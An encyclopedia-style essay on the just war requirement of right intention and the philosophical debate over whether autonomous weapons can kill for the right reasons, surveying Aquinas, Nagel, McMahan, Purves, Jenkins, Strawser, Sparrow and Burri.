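# Can autonomous weapons act for the right reasons? The debate over right intention in war

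## Right intention in just war theory, and whether it can make a killing wrong

Just war theory is the tradition of moral thought about when people may wage war and how they may fight it. Christian theologians began it, and secular philosophers, military academies and international lawyers now carry it on. One of its oldest requirements is right intention, which means that whoever wages war must fight for the aim that justifies the war and not for some other aim that the war happens to serve.

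The requirement of right intention is now also used in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser extended the requirement from the decision to go to war to each killing in the war, and argued that machines cannot meet it because they cannot act for reasons. Their argument depends on the answers to two older questions: whether anyone's state of mind affects the justice of a killing in war, and if so, whose.

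### Just cause and right intention

Just war theorists divide their subject in two. *Jus ad bellum* governs the decision to go to war and, as Seth Lazar points out in *Just War Theory*, the decision to keep fighting one. *Jus in bello* governs conduct in war, chiefly whom one may attack and how much harm one may do. Modern writers usually place right intention only in *jus ad bellum*. A review of Murphy's book *War's Ends* in the magazine *America* gives a typical list of six conditions for going to war: competent authority, just cause, right intention, a reasonable hope of success, last resort, and proportionality (the war must not do more harm than its end is worth).

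Just cause and right intention are easily confused, but a just cause depends on the situation, whereas right intention depends on the people who fight. Suppose that one country invades another, and a third state sends its army to drive the invader out. The invasion gives the third state a just cause. But if its government cares nothing for the invaded country and has joined the war to loot the mines along the border, it lacks right intention. A nation of pacifists that lets an invader in without firing a shot also has a just cause for war, even though nobody fights for it.

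An intention is what an agent aims to bring about, and a motive is why the agent cares about bringing it about. The greedy government may sincerely intend to expel the invader, since it cannot reach the mines otherwise. In that case its intention includes the just aim, and only its motive is bad. Whether "right intention" rules out such a government depends on whether the phrase refers to intention or motive, and it could mean either.

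### Augustine and Aquinas

The requirement goes back to Augustine of Hippo (354–430). His *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean* defends the wars of Moses, which the Manichaeans, a rival religious movement, condemned. Augustine argues that the real evils in war are love of violence, vengeful cruelty, implacable hatred and the lust for power. He dismisses objections to the deaths of people who would soon have died anyway as "mere cowardly dislike". The evils he lists are all dispositions, so two soldiers could strike the same blow while only one of them has any of these evils in him.

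In a letter to Boniface, a Roman general, Augustine advises him to want peace, to wage war only from necessity, and to show mercy to the defeated (*Letters of St. Augustin*). He writes, "Let necessity, therefore, and not your will, slay the enemy who fights against you." Augustine is counselling a soldier about the state of his soul. It is much less clear that he thinks a soldier who kills with hatred wrongs the person he kills as well as harming himself.

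In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas made right intention a condition of just war. In his treatment of *War* in the *Summa Theologiae*, a just war needs the authority of a ruler, a just cause (the people attacked must deserve it because of some fault) and an upright intention to promote good and avoid evil. He adds, importantly for the modern debate, that a depraved intention can make a war impermissible even if a legitimate ruler declares it for a just cause. The first condition concerns the ruler, but the third applies to "those who engage in the war", which can include the soldiers who fight it.

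Elsewhere in the *Summa*, Aquinas applies the requirement of right intention to individual killings. He argues that an act can have two effects, only one of them intended, and that the intended effect determines what kind of act it is. A private person may therefore use force that kills an attacker, provided he intends to save his own life and not to kill, and uses no more force than he needs. Soldiers may intend to kill if they do so for the sake of the public good, but even they sin if private passions move them. So the idea that each killing in war needs a right intention is much older than the debate about autonomous weapons.

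Later writers traced the doctrine of double effect to that passage. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes knowingly cause harm as a side effect, even if it would be wrong to cause that harm as an end or as a means, provided the good at stake is in proportion to the harm. Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas held this doctrine. Weiss (2017) argues in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent* that Aquinas opposed even the unintended killing of innocent people in war, which would set him apart from Augustine and from most of the tradition that cites him.

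### Whose intention it has to be

The requirement of right intention can apply to the state that goes to war, the commander who orders an attack, or the soldier who carries it out. Caron Gentry and Amy Eckert observe that the just war tradition treats the state as the body that can have a right intention. This was easier to assume when a prince decided whether to go to war. In a modern legislature, some members may vote for a war to help victims, some for oil and some with the next election in mind, and nobody has a good method for combining these motives into one intention. Lazar writes that the condition "now receives almost no attention", and he thinks this is right because the condition belongs to an age when princes went to war and theorists wrote to guide the princes' confessors.

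That explains the neglect of right intention at the level of the state, but the question remains for individuals, such as a pilot and the officer who briefs her, because they have ordinary minds. Intentions can also differ between levels. For example, a commander may order a raid for a good reason while the pilot flies it for a terrible one.

### Why the law of war does not test motives

International law does not require soldiers to fight from good motives. Lazar identifies three principles under the law of armed conflict. Soldiers must not intentionally attack noncombatants, any side-effect harm to noncombatants must be proportionate to the goal of the attack, and soldiers must choose the least harmful feasible means. The articles behind these principles in the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions concern the target, the expected harm, the anticipated military advantage,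 and the available precautions. So a gunner who shells a barracks does not break the law by acting out of hatred rather than duty.

The legality of an attack can depend on its aim, but not on why the soldier wants a lawful target destroyed. Intentional attacks on civilians are illegal, and the same protocol prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them.

There are good reasons for the law to omit motive. It has to bind both sides, and both usually think they are in the right, so the protocol's preamble excludes any distinction based on the causes for which the parties fight. A test of motive would revive the dispute over who is in the right, because each army could call the other's soldiers hateful and deny them protection on that ground. Motive would also be hard to prove. A tribunal can find out what a gunner hit and what information he had, but a frightened man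 in battle has several motives at once and may not know which one moved him. Finally, the main purpose of these rules is to limit suffering, which depends on what an attack hits and not on the attacker's motive.

None of this shows that motives are morally irrelevant. Lazar imagines a society so violent that the only workable law permits every assault short of murder. Its citizens would have reason to keep that law, but assault would still be wrong. Many philosophers of war likewise would not change the actual law of armed conflict, even though they think it permits a good deal of wrongful killing.

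### Nagel on hostility between persons

*War and Massacre* (Nagel 1972) argues against justifying any measure in war by its results, as defenders of American conduct in Vietnam commonly did at the time. Nagel starts instead from the claim that hostility is a relation between persons, and that something about the person attacked must make the attack appropriate. Machine-gunning a man who is throwing grenades at you meets this condition because you are responding to the threat he poses. Machine-gunning his wife and children to distract him does not, even though it may stop him just as well.

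On Nagel's account, whether you may kill someone in war depends little on their guilt. You may kill a blameless conscript who is driving a tank at you, even if he feels only love, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war. The condition also limits which weapons you may use. He thinks napalm and flamethrowers attack the human being as well as the soldier, because they burn and disfigure far beyond what stopping him requires.

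Nagel bases his restrictions on a principle that he admits he can state only roughly: anyone who deliberately does something to another person must aim the act at him "as a subject", and the act must express an attitude that he could recognise as directed at him. Violence that does not meet this condition becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". The principle requires a certain stance toward the person one kills, not just the absence of a bad aim, so it gives more support than double effect does to the view that a killing with no mind behind it wrongs the victim. However, the restrictions that Nagel derives from it are mostly on targets and weapons, and an observer could check nearly all of them without knowing what the soldier thought or felt.

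Nagel had doubts about double effect as a general test. If an air force bombs a village of a hundred people to kill the twenty guerrillas among them, one can describe its means as killing everyone in the village, which makes the civilian deaths intended. One can also describe its means as bombing the area where the guerrillas are, which makes the same deaths a side effect. Nagel preferred to distinguish what one does to people from what merely happens to them as a result. By that standard, the air force slaughters the villagers under either description.

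### Two pilots and one bomb

In the standard test case, two pilots fighting on the just side of a war differ only in their intentions. Each drops the same bomb on the same munitions factory, next to a children's hospital, and each bomb destroys both buildings, kills the same children and helps to win the war. The first pilot, the tactical bomber, aims at the factory and foresees the children's deaths with regret. The second, the terror bomber, aims at the children to frighten the enemy into surrender, and he bombs the factory only because the explosion will be large enough to bring down the hospital.

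According to the doctrine of double effect, the first pilot may act permissibly and the second does not. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought this absurd. If a pilot asked in advance whether he may drop the bomb, we would have to answer that it depends on what he would intend. He would then have to examine his own intentions, even though everything that counts for or against the raid (the factory, the children, the war) lies outside his mind. She concluded that intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible, only on whether the agent is at fault, and that a person can be gravely at fault in doing something that is not wrong to do. So if the raid is permissible for one pilot, it is permissible for both, even though the terror bomber is a worse man.

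Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, reached a similar view but gave intention a larger role. An intention can help predict what someone will do next, since a pilot who wants the children dead may come back if he misses them. It also affects the meaning of the act, which is what the act shows about the agent's attitude to other people, and so how far others may blame him. But Scanlon did not think that intending the deaths, rather than only foreseeing them, makes a raid wrong in itself. In war, the rule against knowingly killing innocent people has an exception for attacks that bring a proportionate military advantage. He thought terror bombing is wrong because killing people to create terror does not fall under that exception.

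McMahan (2009) gives the fullest reply in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. He grants that people do not normally decide what they may do by inspecting their intentions, since someone who wants to act rightly forms an intention only after settling what is permissible. But the terror bomber already has his reason, so he can sensibly ask whether he may drop the bomb for that reason. Thomson agrees that the reason cannot justify killing children, and McMahan sees nothing odd in telling the bomber that he may not act on it.

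Thomson's other example is harder for McMahan. Alfred wants his sick wife dead and plans to give her what he believes is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Surely he may give it to her, and it looks perverse that a woman should have to die because her husband has bad intentions. McMahan answers that Alfred may give her the medicine, and may even be required to, but not in order to kill her. He admits that Alfred's false belief complicates the case, because what is permissible given the facts can differ from what is permissible given the agent's beliefs. He adds that the rest of us should encourage Alfred to go ahead, although Alfred would be acting impermissibly. This position is uncomfortable, but it is consistent if one's own wrongdoing matters morally in a way that preventing other people's wrongdoing does not.

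Scanlon's version of the objection is that people cannot choose which considerations strike them as reasons, and permissibility applies only to what they can choose. Suppose a woman rescues a man she hates only to stop his heir, her political rival, from inheriting money for a campaign. Scanlon argues that telling her to rescue him for the right reason is useless. McMahan answers that wanting to keep money from a rival is not wrongful, so the rescuer does nothing impermissible. He adds that Scanlon's premise would excuse too much. If a man felt no concern for a drowning stranger and had nothing to gain by saving her, he could not choose to act on the only reason he has to save her, so letting her drown could not be wrong.

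McMahan begins that answer by narrowing his claim. He holds that people must not act for a wrongful reason, which is a weaker demand than that they act for the right one. Many acceptable reasons fall between the two, such as fear of prison when it is someone's only reason for not stealing. Something that kills without intending anything would have neither a right intention nor a wrongful one, so McMahan's rule as he states it gives no ground for condemning it.

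McMahan also separates the commander's responsibility from the pilot's. In one case, a commander has correctly judged that the good a raid on the factory would do outweighs the civilian deaths it would cause. Two pilots are available. One would fly the raid for the right reason but would probably miss or be shot down, while the other is superb and wants to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send the second pilot, even though that pilot will act wrongly. In his view, the commander has some moral reasons not to, but the success of the mission outweighs them. So even a leading defender of intention allows a commander to use someone who acts for bad reasons, if the raid itself is justified.

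McMahan's best argument is that other moral beliefs become hard to defend if intention is irrelevant. Most people believe that terrorism is wrong and that some wars are just, though even just wars kill innocent people as a side effect. Without intention, something else must distinguish the two kinds of killing. Jonathan Bennett accepted that terror bombing may sometimes be permissible, while others have tightened the rule against unintended killing until almost no modern war could satisfy it. Scanlon's appeal to military advantage avoids both results. McMahan tests it with a third pilot, who bombs a district of government supporters in a country that surrenders automatically when support for the war falls below a threshold. The deaths end the war directly rather than through terror. Military advantage matters only because it leads to victory, so McMahan cannot see why an attack that achieves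 victory without it should be worse, yet almost everyone would condemn this pilot.

Scanlon could reply that in this case the deaths cause the victory, while in the tactical bomber's case they are a by-product. McMahan finds it hard to believe that causal order alone matters so much when nobody's purpose is taken into account. He seems right, but his positive case for intention is modest. He concedes that including intention might not occur to him if he were designing morality from scratch, and he defends it as the simplest explanation of convictions that most people are unwilling to give up. Readers who hold those convictions loosely will find his argument less persuasive.

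Karol Wołk describes Scanlon's target as an absolutist version of double effect, in which permissibility depends solely on the agent's intention. The more usual version, as McMahan and Nagel state it, also requires the harm to be proportionate to the good, so an argument against the absolutist version may not refute it.

### Whether going to war requires it

The same disagreement arises about states. Frances Kamm, who sides with Thomson and Scanlon, holds that leaders who wage an otherwise justified war for bad reasons deserve no praise but have done nothing wrong. In *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition*, Janzen (2016) argues for dropping the condition from *jus ad bellum* because, properly understood, it adds nothing essential to our assessment of a war.

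Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers behind the 2015 argument about machines, also criticize the criterion in *Right Intention and the Ends of War* (2016). They separate two main readings. On the first, a state has right intention if it plans to achieve its just cause while keeping to the principles of just war. They argue that this makes the criterion superfluous, because the requirement of a reasonable chance of success already covers it. On the second, the motives that explain why the state went to war must be of the right kind. This adds a further requirement, which the greedy government that wants the mines would fail. But Purves and Jenkins think that this reading may lead to an infinite regress, and that the criterion has no plausible interpretation unless someone can stop the regress. They count this as a reason to keep it out of the law of armed conflict. *Right Intention*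 (2018), in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, replies to them and to Janzen.

*Deploying Racist Soldiers* defends a blunter position, that the morality of war is fundamentally about outcomes. Reasons still matter on this view because they change how people act. An army that came for the mines will probably march on them first and be slow to leave. This explains much of the ordinary suspicion of states that fight for loot, without any claim about the inner life of governments. But the two pilots' conduct is identical by stipulation, so anyone who adopts this view has to accept that the terror bomber did nothing wrong that the tactical bomber did not also do. The 2015 argument depends on the opposite view, that the reasons behind a killing can count against it even when the conduct and the results are the same.

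## The 2015 argument that machines cannot kill for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser tried to justify the widespread moral aversion to autonomous weapons. They thought most existing arguments against these weapons had one of two faults.

Some arguments depended on the current technology. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that an autonomous weapon could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge how much force is proportionate, but better sensors and software might solve both problems. Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument looks more principled. He held that nobody could fairly be blamed if such a weapon committed a war crime, because the programmer and the commander did not choose the attack and punishing a machine makes no sense. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*,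 Skerker, Purves and Jenkins recall an answer two of them had given earlier, that if a weapon never makes mistakes, it hardly matters that nobody would be to blame for one.

Other arguments against autonomous weapons would also condemn driverless cars. A driverless car can kill someone by an error for which nobody is clearly responsible, yet most people welcome driverless cars. The 2015 paper therefore proposes two objections meant to avoid this problem and to hold even if the technology improves. One is about moral judgment and the other is about acting for reasons.

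The 2015 argument concerns a narrow weapon system. It may choose targets in ways that even its makers cannot explain, but it cannot play chess, diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass for a human in conversation. General-purpose AI models can now do all of these things, so the description no longer fits AI in general. It may still fit the weapons that armies want, since a weapon does not need unrelated skills such as chess.

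### Whether moral judgment follows rules

The objection about moral judgment is that computers follow rules that their programmers write, but moral judgment does not reduce to rules, so computers cannot exercise it.

Most of the paper defends the claim that moral judgment does not reduce to rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that general principles are part of moral judgment at all. Even philosophers who favor rules, such as John Stuart Mill and Brad Hooker, agree that people need judgment to apply them. For example, the rule against disproportionate harm does not tell an officer whether destroying a particular bridge is worth the lives of the people living beside it. The paper does not say exactly what moral judgment requires. It might be consciousness,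 practical wisdom or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts about cases until they fit together, but the paper argues that a programmed machine lacks all of these.

John Danaher, who writes about the ethics and law of technology, replied in December 2015 on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He had some sympathy with McDowell's view of morality but doubted the paper's account of machines. In machine learning, programmers give the machine a large set of sample cases and a statistical method for finding patterns in them, and the machine arrives at its own principles rather than following ones the programmers wrote down. Danaher also mentioned brain emulation, in which engineers would copy the workings of a person's brain in a computer without first having to state what that person knows about morality.

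Since 2015, machine learning has become the usual way to build advanced AI. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the 2015 argument's picture of AI outdated and cites AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go better than the best human players. A chess program that learns in a similar way becomes sensitive to things like the safety of its king, even if nobody has given it a rule about that. In Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen discusses an attempt to do the same for morality with a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3. The system's makers were surprised when people overestimated what it could do.

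The 2015 argument can't be defended by saying that a neural network still follows rules of arithmetic, because McDowell's argument is about moral rules. Human neurons obey the laws of physics, and nobody concludes that humans cannot exercise moral judgment. So even if nobody can write morality down as a code, a machine might still learn to judge cases well. Whether it would judge them well enough to fight a war is an empirical question, the kind the 2015 argument was meant to avoid.

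They anticipated a milder version of this complaint, that their objection seems contingent because their claims about morality and machines could turn out to be false. They answered that if the claims are true, they are true "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". That is a fair reply, since any argument of principle fails if its premises are false. But as Danaher says, the premises are too uncertain to persuade everyone to give up a weapon that might save lives.

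### Acting for a reason

The objection about reasons does not depend on whether morality reduces to rules. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, describes it as an objection that applies even if machines can make moral decisions just as good as ours. The argument runs:

1. Whoever or whatever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
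2. Acting for a reason requires either beliefs and desires or the ability to take something as a reason.
3. Autonomous weapons have no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything as a reason.
4. So autonomous weapons cannot act for reasons at all, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.
5. So there is a pro tanto reason not to deploy autonomous weapons, meaning a real reason that other reasons can outweigh.

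The paper cites Augustine, Aquinas and Nagel to support its first premise, which applies right intention to each killing. It also borrows an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. If you give Mary flowers to cheer her up, you act generously, but if you give her them to make her boyfriend jealous, you act spitefully. Your aim changes what kind of act it is and how good it is, although an onlooker would see no difference.

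This example gives the argument too little support, because giving flowers out of spite is unattractive but hardly forbidden. The argument also draws on Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, on which an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the same reasons that make it right. On that account, machines can never perform morally worthy acts. But right acts often lack moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears getting caught deserves no credit, but he has still done what he should. Michael Slote holds the stronger view that an act is right only if its motive is virtuous. His view would support the first premise, but it would also make the fearful shopkeeper's honest dealing wrong, which few people will accept.

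The second premise covers two accounts of acting for a reason. On the belief-desire account, which Skerker and colleagues associate with Donald Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a related belief lead her to act. A sentry fires because she wants to protect the camp and believes that the man at the fence is attacking it. On the other account, she fires because she takes the man's attack to count in favour of firing. For Scanlon, taking something as a reason is an attitude much like a belief that it counts as one. For Mark Schroeder, it is a kind of salience, in which you find yourself thinking about that consideration when you think about the act. The premise is that machines cannot act for a reason on any of these accounts, so the argument does not require choosing between them.

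The argument then depends on what beliefs and desires are. Suppose a weapon's software classifies a man as armed and the weapon fires as a result. If a belief is just a stored representation that guides behaviour, the weapon believes that the man is armed. Sparrow was willing to speak of machines' "beliefs" and "desires", at least in inverted commas, and The Gradient follows him. Purves and colleagues explicitly reject this language. Skerker and colleagues say that the necessary mental states probably require consciousness, so a representation that nobody experiences would not be enough. The third premise depends on this position, which is respectable but disputed in the philosophy of mind.

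The paper also considers what would follow if its argument were wrong and a machine could become an excellent moral agent. It suggests that we might then have to hand over all our moral decisions to the machine, rather than ban it from the battlefield. The paper treats this prospect as troubling in its own right.

### The Racist Soldier and the Sociopathic Soldier

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth alone. The fourth is about a defect in the weapon, but the weapon does nothing wrong by having it, just as a falling rock does nothing wrong. The fifth is about the people who deploy the weapon. The 2015 paper connects the two steps by describing two soldiers whom it seems wrong to deploy.

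In the Racist Soldier example, a man fights for a country that is defending itself against invasion, so his cause is just. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and obeys the rules of war, but he kills out of hatred for the enemy's people. According to the 2015 paper, as quoted in Madock's *Robot warfare* (2024), it would be wrong to deploy this man, and the likely explanation is that he acts for the wrong reasons. The paper extends this judgment to autonomous weapons, arguing that they would not act for the right reasons either.

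But hatred is a wrong reason, and a machine has no reasons at all, so the argument requires an example of a soldier who lacks the right reasons without having wicked ones.

*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) quotes the Sociopathic Soldier case in full. The soldier is not a sadist and takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would do to someone as a reason against it. His country has a just cause. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers without seeing anything bad in their suffering. He attacks only legitimate targets and causes no disproportionate harm, though not for moral reasons. This restraint matters because if he killed indiscriminately, as he does in Madock's paraphrase, he would be objectionable for what he did, and the case would not show whether his reasons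 matter.

The authors expect us to be uneasy about sending this man to war, and equally uneasy about sending a machine. Most people probably are uneasy about him, but it isn't clear that his lack of moral reasons explains it. We may simply not trust him. Even if we stipulate that he obeys the rules, it is hard to stop wondering what he would do if someone ordered him to shoot prisoners, since their suffering would give him no reason to refuse. The same worry applies to a machine, but it is about what the machine might do, and engineers could in principle remove it.

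A sociopath also lacks something that we expect of human beings but not of guard dogs. A guard dog bites intruders without any thought for their rights, and we don't call it a sociopath. A sociopath also acts for reasons, such as his love of following orders, whereas the machine in the 2015 argument does not and may be closer to a rifle.

Even if the soldier's motives are a serious defect, that alone does not show that the commander who sends him does wrong. McMahan's commander has some moral reasons not to send the murderous pilot, but is still permitted to send him. This agrees with the 2015 paper's conclusion, but it also suggests that those reasons may be fairly weak.

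"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" replies that foreseeing a few sociopaths will get into an army is different from adopting a policy of deploying them in large numbers. Armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but using autonomous weapons would be a policy. The paper also describes a state whose official policy is to deploy racists, so that the state itself endorses the soldiers' hatred. This example makes the deployer's wrong easier to see. But a state that recruits racists because they hate the enemy has bad reasons of its own, and a state that seeks out sociopaths because they feel nothing for the people they kill shows a disturbing attitude to those people. A commander might deploy machines because they will kill fewer civilians, which is an excellent reason. If the state's attitude is what troubles us in the policy cases, our judgment about them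 does not carry over to the commander.

The examples of the two soldiers give only weak support to the inference that deploying a weapon is wrong because it cannot act for the right reasons. They are most persuasive if the commander could instead send an equally effective soldier who cares about the people he kills. Most of us would then send the soldier who cares, but we might do so even if we thought his caring mattered only a little.

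### How much the reason weighs

"Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" does not call for an absolute ban. It argues that there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, but accepts that other reasons could outweigh it, for example if the weapons behaved much better than human soldiers. The paper still holds that the objection is not contingent, because the reason against deployment remains even when it is outweighed. On this view, better technology can strengthen the case for deployment without removing the reason against it.

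Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish empirical mistakes (such as taking a shepherd's stick for a rifle), practical mistakes (such as firing too late) and moral mistakes. They think machines may make fewer mistakes of the first two kinds than people do, since machines do not get tired, bored or angry. But they think machines would still make moral mistakes, because machines cannot act for moral reasons. It seems odd, though, to call it a mistake when a machine attacks the right target, at the right time, with the right amount of force.

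Danaher uses invented figures to illustrate the choice between a human soldier and a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads the situation, so he picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. The machine cannot act for moral reasons but picks an inappropriate target only 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier means fifteen more inappropriate targets. It would be very hard to tell the families of the dead that their relatives died so that the other killings could be done for the right reasons.

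If the machine and the soldier both went wrong 5% of the time, the authors' objection would favour the soldier. The difficult cases are those in which the machine goes wrong somewhat less often, and the authors do not say how many more wrongful deaths we should accept so that the killing is done for the right reasons. Without some answer, their objection settles the matter only when the machine is no better than the soldier.

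Their own example of landmines raises another difficulty. An ordinary landmine kills whoever steps on it. Suppose engineers add sensors and software so that a new mine explodes only under enemy soldiers. The authors concede that the new mine faces a serious pro tanto objection that the old one does not, because only the new mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that the new mine would be a moral improvement in one respect, since ordinary mines often kill civilians.

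That overall verdict is sensible, but the objection to the new mine is strange. In a field that only enemy soldiers ever cross, both mines would kill the same people, so the new mine would lose its advantage. On the authors' view, we would then have a serious reason to prefer the mine that cannot tell a soldier from a child. Neither mine acts for reasons, and it is hard to see why the ability to spare children should count against a mine even slightly. The authors have to answer that the new mine makes a decision and the old one does not. But if a machine has no beliefs or desires and takes nothing as a reason, it is not obvious that it decides anything.

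### Driverless cars

The argument about weapons also seems to apply to driverless cars. If a car's brakes fail, it might have to hit either one pedestrian or five, and it would not act for moral reasons.

The paper gives two differences between driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which are meant to work together. Driverless cars are built for the peaceful purpose of carrying people safely, and killing is not part of their normal operation. They would also make lethal decisions rarely, whereas autonomous weapons would make them all the time.

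Dombrovszki finds neither difference convincing. He says the comparison of numbers should leave out enemy combatants, because just war theory allows soldiers to kill them. If we count only accidental killings of civilians, weapons are still worse than cars, but not by much. He adds that the 2015 paper does not specify how many lethal decisions a machine may make.

This reply misses the authors' point, because they think that killing even a legitimate target requires the right reasons. They also don't need to set a maximum number of lethal decisions. If each one counts a little against using the machine, a machine that makes thousands of them is worse than a machine that makes one.

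His reply about purpose is better. An army fighting a just war may use autonomous weapons to protect innocent people and bring peace sooner, which are also good purposes. In an unjust war, the army's attacks are wrong whether it uses rifles or robots. One could also object that the maker's purpose has no place in the 2015 argument. Its first premise covers anything that decides matters of life and death, and a self-driving car that "chooses" between pedestrians has no more moral reasons than a weapon has. If the peaceful purpose of the car's makers can make up for that, it is unclear why a commander's good purpose cannot do the same for a weapon.

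If the distinction between autonomous weapons and driverless cars fails, the 2015 paper allows its objection to count against the cars too, on the grounds that AI of any kind should meet a high standard before it makes decisions about life and death. In the paper's words, "It is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar." This position is consistent, but it gives up the aim of opposing autonomous weapons without also opposing driverless cars. It also makes the objection less persuasive to anyone who thinks that a car that prevents thousands of deaths needs no moral reasons of its own.

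Dombrovszki also questions whether soldiers need right intentions. He argues that commanders bear the responsibility for what their soldiers do, so it may be enough for the commander to give the order with the right intention. He overstates the commanders' responsibility, since soldiers can themselves be tried for war crimes. But being responsible for obeying the rules does not mean a soldier must also have good motives for obeying them. Dombrovszki adds that the resemblance between a military robot and the Sociopathic Soldier is deliberate, because armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense. On this view, the weapon needs no intentions because the people who build and deploy it supply them.

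## Replies from 2016 to 2021: does the weapon act, or the commander?

Several philosophers had made a similar reply before Dombrovszki. They argued that if the weapon is only a means of killing, the reasons that matter are those of the people who use it, above all the officer who orders the attack. But this reply works only if the officer still counts as the killer when a machine has picked the target.

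### Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves on respect

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argued for banning autonomous weapons but conceded that in some settings they could reliably tell military targets from civilian ones. Few civilians are at risk in anti-submarine warfare, and tanks have radar and infrared signatures unlike those of cars and trucks. So he looked for an objection that would hold even if the machine chose its targets well.

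Sparrow based his argument on Nagel's principle that violence must be aimed at a person as a subject. On Sparrow's reading, a killing in war requires a relationship between two agents, in which the killer acknowledges what about the target makes the attack permissible. If a machine selects the target, nobody decides that this person should die, so the relationship is missing.

Sparrow saw that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is a tool, the relationship is between the officer and the people she means to kill, and it can exist even though she doesn't know who they are. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away doesn't know whom it will kill, and when soldiers lay a mine, its victims haven't even been determined yet. If these weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon isn't. Sparrow notes that the comparison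 may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

He did not think the tool view was clearly right either. The more its advocates praise a machine for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to believe that it only carries out an officer's intention. But he accepted that some of the weapons then in development would have no agency.

Sparrow's argument against those weapons relied on convention. Societies differ over what counts as mutilating a corpse, but doing what one's own society regards as mutilation is still wrong, because it expresses contempt for the dead. Sparrow cited a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He took it to show that most people think killing by robot treats human beings like vermin, and thought this enough to justify a treaty against the weapons. He admitted that this case is much weaker than critics of the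 weapons would like. It also depends on a doubtful reading of the survey, since people may dislike armed robots for fear that they will malfunction.

Jenkins and Purves, two of the three philosophers behind the 2015 argument, then defended the weapons against Sparrow. Their reply (2016) appeared in the same journal and was also titled *Robots and Respect*. They argued that autonomous weapons convey the same attitude to the enemy as accepted weapons do. They added that if sending soldiers would be permissible, but sending machines would kill fewer civilians, then sending the machines is compatible with respect. Skerker and colleagues explain how this uses Nagel against Sparrow. Nagel condemned attacking an army through the lives of its countrymen, and that objection would not apply to a weapon that never harmed civilians.

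This reply is awkward for the 2015 argument. If an officer can show the enemy respect through a machine, it is not clear why she can't also act for her own reasons through one. Jenkins and Purves could say that respect is one requirement and that whatever selects the target must also act for the right reasons. But they would then have to explain what is missing when an officer who respects the enemy sends a machine for good reasons. In a note, they also say that AlphaGo and Watson, a computer that beat human champions at a quiz game, made worries about machine "understanding" moot, because such machines outperform people whether or not they understand what they are doing. Their own objection about moral judgment, made a year earlier, was much the same kind of worry.

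Sparrow's reply, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the old idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He argues that this must mean more than that they cannot spare civilians, because soldiers can fence off and mark a minefield, and because the rules that protect civilians would otherwise make the idea redundant. If a weapon is evil in itself, using it is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives, so Jenkins and Purves need to do more than point to the civilians spared. Sparrow also returns to the view that the robot's agency makes it implausible to say that whoever launched it killed anyone.

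Skerker and colleagues answer that poison gas and napalm are cruel to the people they hit, but a robot need not be. That seems right, since a missile causes the same injuries whether a robot or a pilot fires it. Sparrow's claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves therefore depends either on convention or on the fact that a robot does the killing.

### Burri's conscientious commander

Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is morally flawed simply because a machine made it. In her view, the machine need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, as long as a conscientious commander deploys it only where it can recognise sufficient conditions for permissible killing.

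Suppose a navy closes a stretch of sea, warns all shipping to leave, and knows that any submarine with a certain acoustic signature belongs to the enemy. The commander can judge in advance that such submarines are legitimate targets, and the weapon only has to find them. It may fail to recognise many other legitimate targets, but that does not matter morally as long as it attacks only those submarines.

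Burri also answers the objection about the right reasons directly. According to Arandjelović's *A Case for "Killer Robots"* (2023), she complains that its proponents never explain why reasons matter if every decision is morally acceptable, so she considers some explanations on their behalf. She rejects one, the comparison with the Sociopathic Soldier, because he is a flawed man whom a decent superior keeps in check, while the weapon in the objection is supposed to make no moral errors. She also considers whether killing without reasons is disrespectful, and whether it matters that such a killing lacks moral worth. She answers that these standards apply only to beings that can act for reasons, which the critics themselves say the weapon cannot do.

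Arandjelović thinks Burri concedes too much, because in his view machines can act for reasons. He defines a reason as a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, and says it makes no difference whether biological or artificial neurons hold it. The 2015 paper rejects this account of mental states, so his argument won't persuade its authors. Burri's answer is more useful because it grants their view of machines.

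Burri thinks that when the risk to a soldier on the just side is very small, the morally best killing is one by a soldier who feels the weight of the decision and acts with empathy and for the right reasons. This is close to the 2015 paper's pro tanto reason against the weapons, but Burri thinks a modest risk to the soldier can outweigh that reason.

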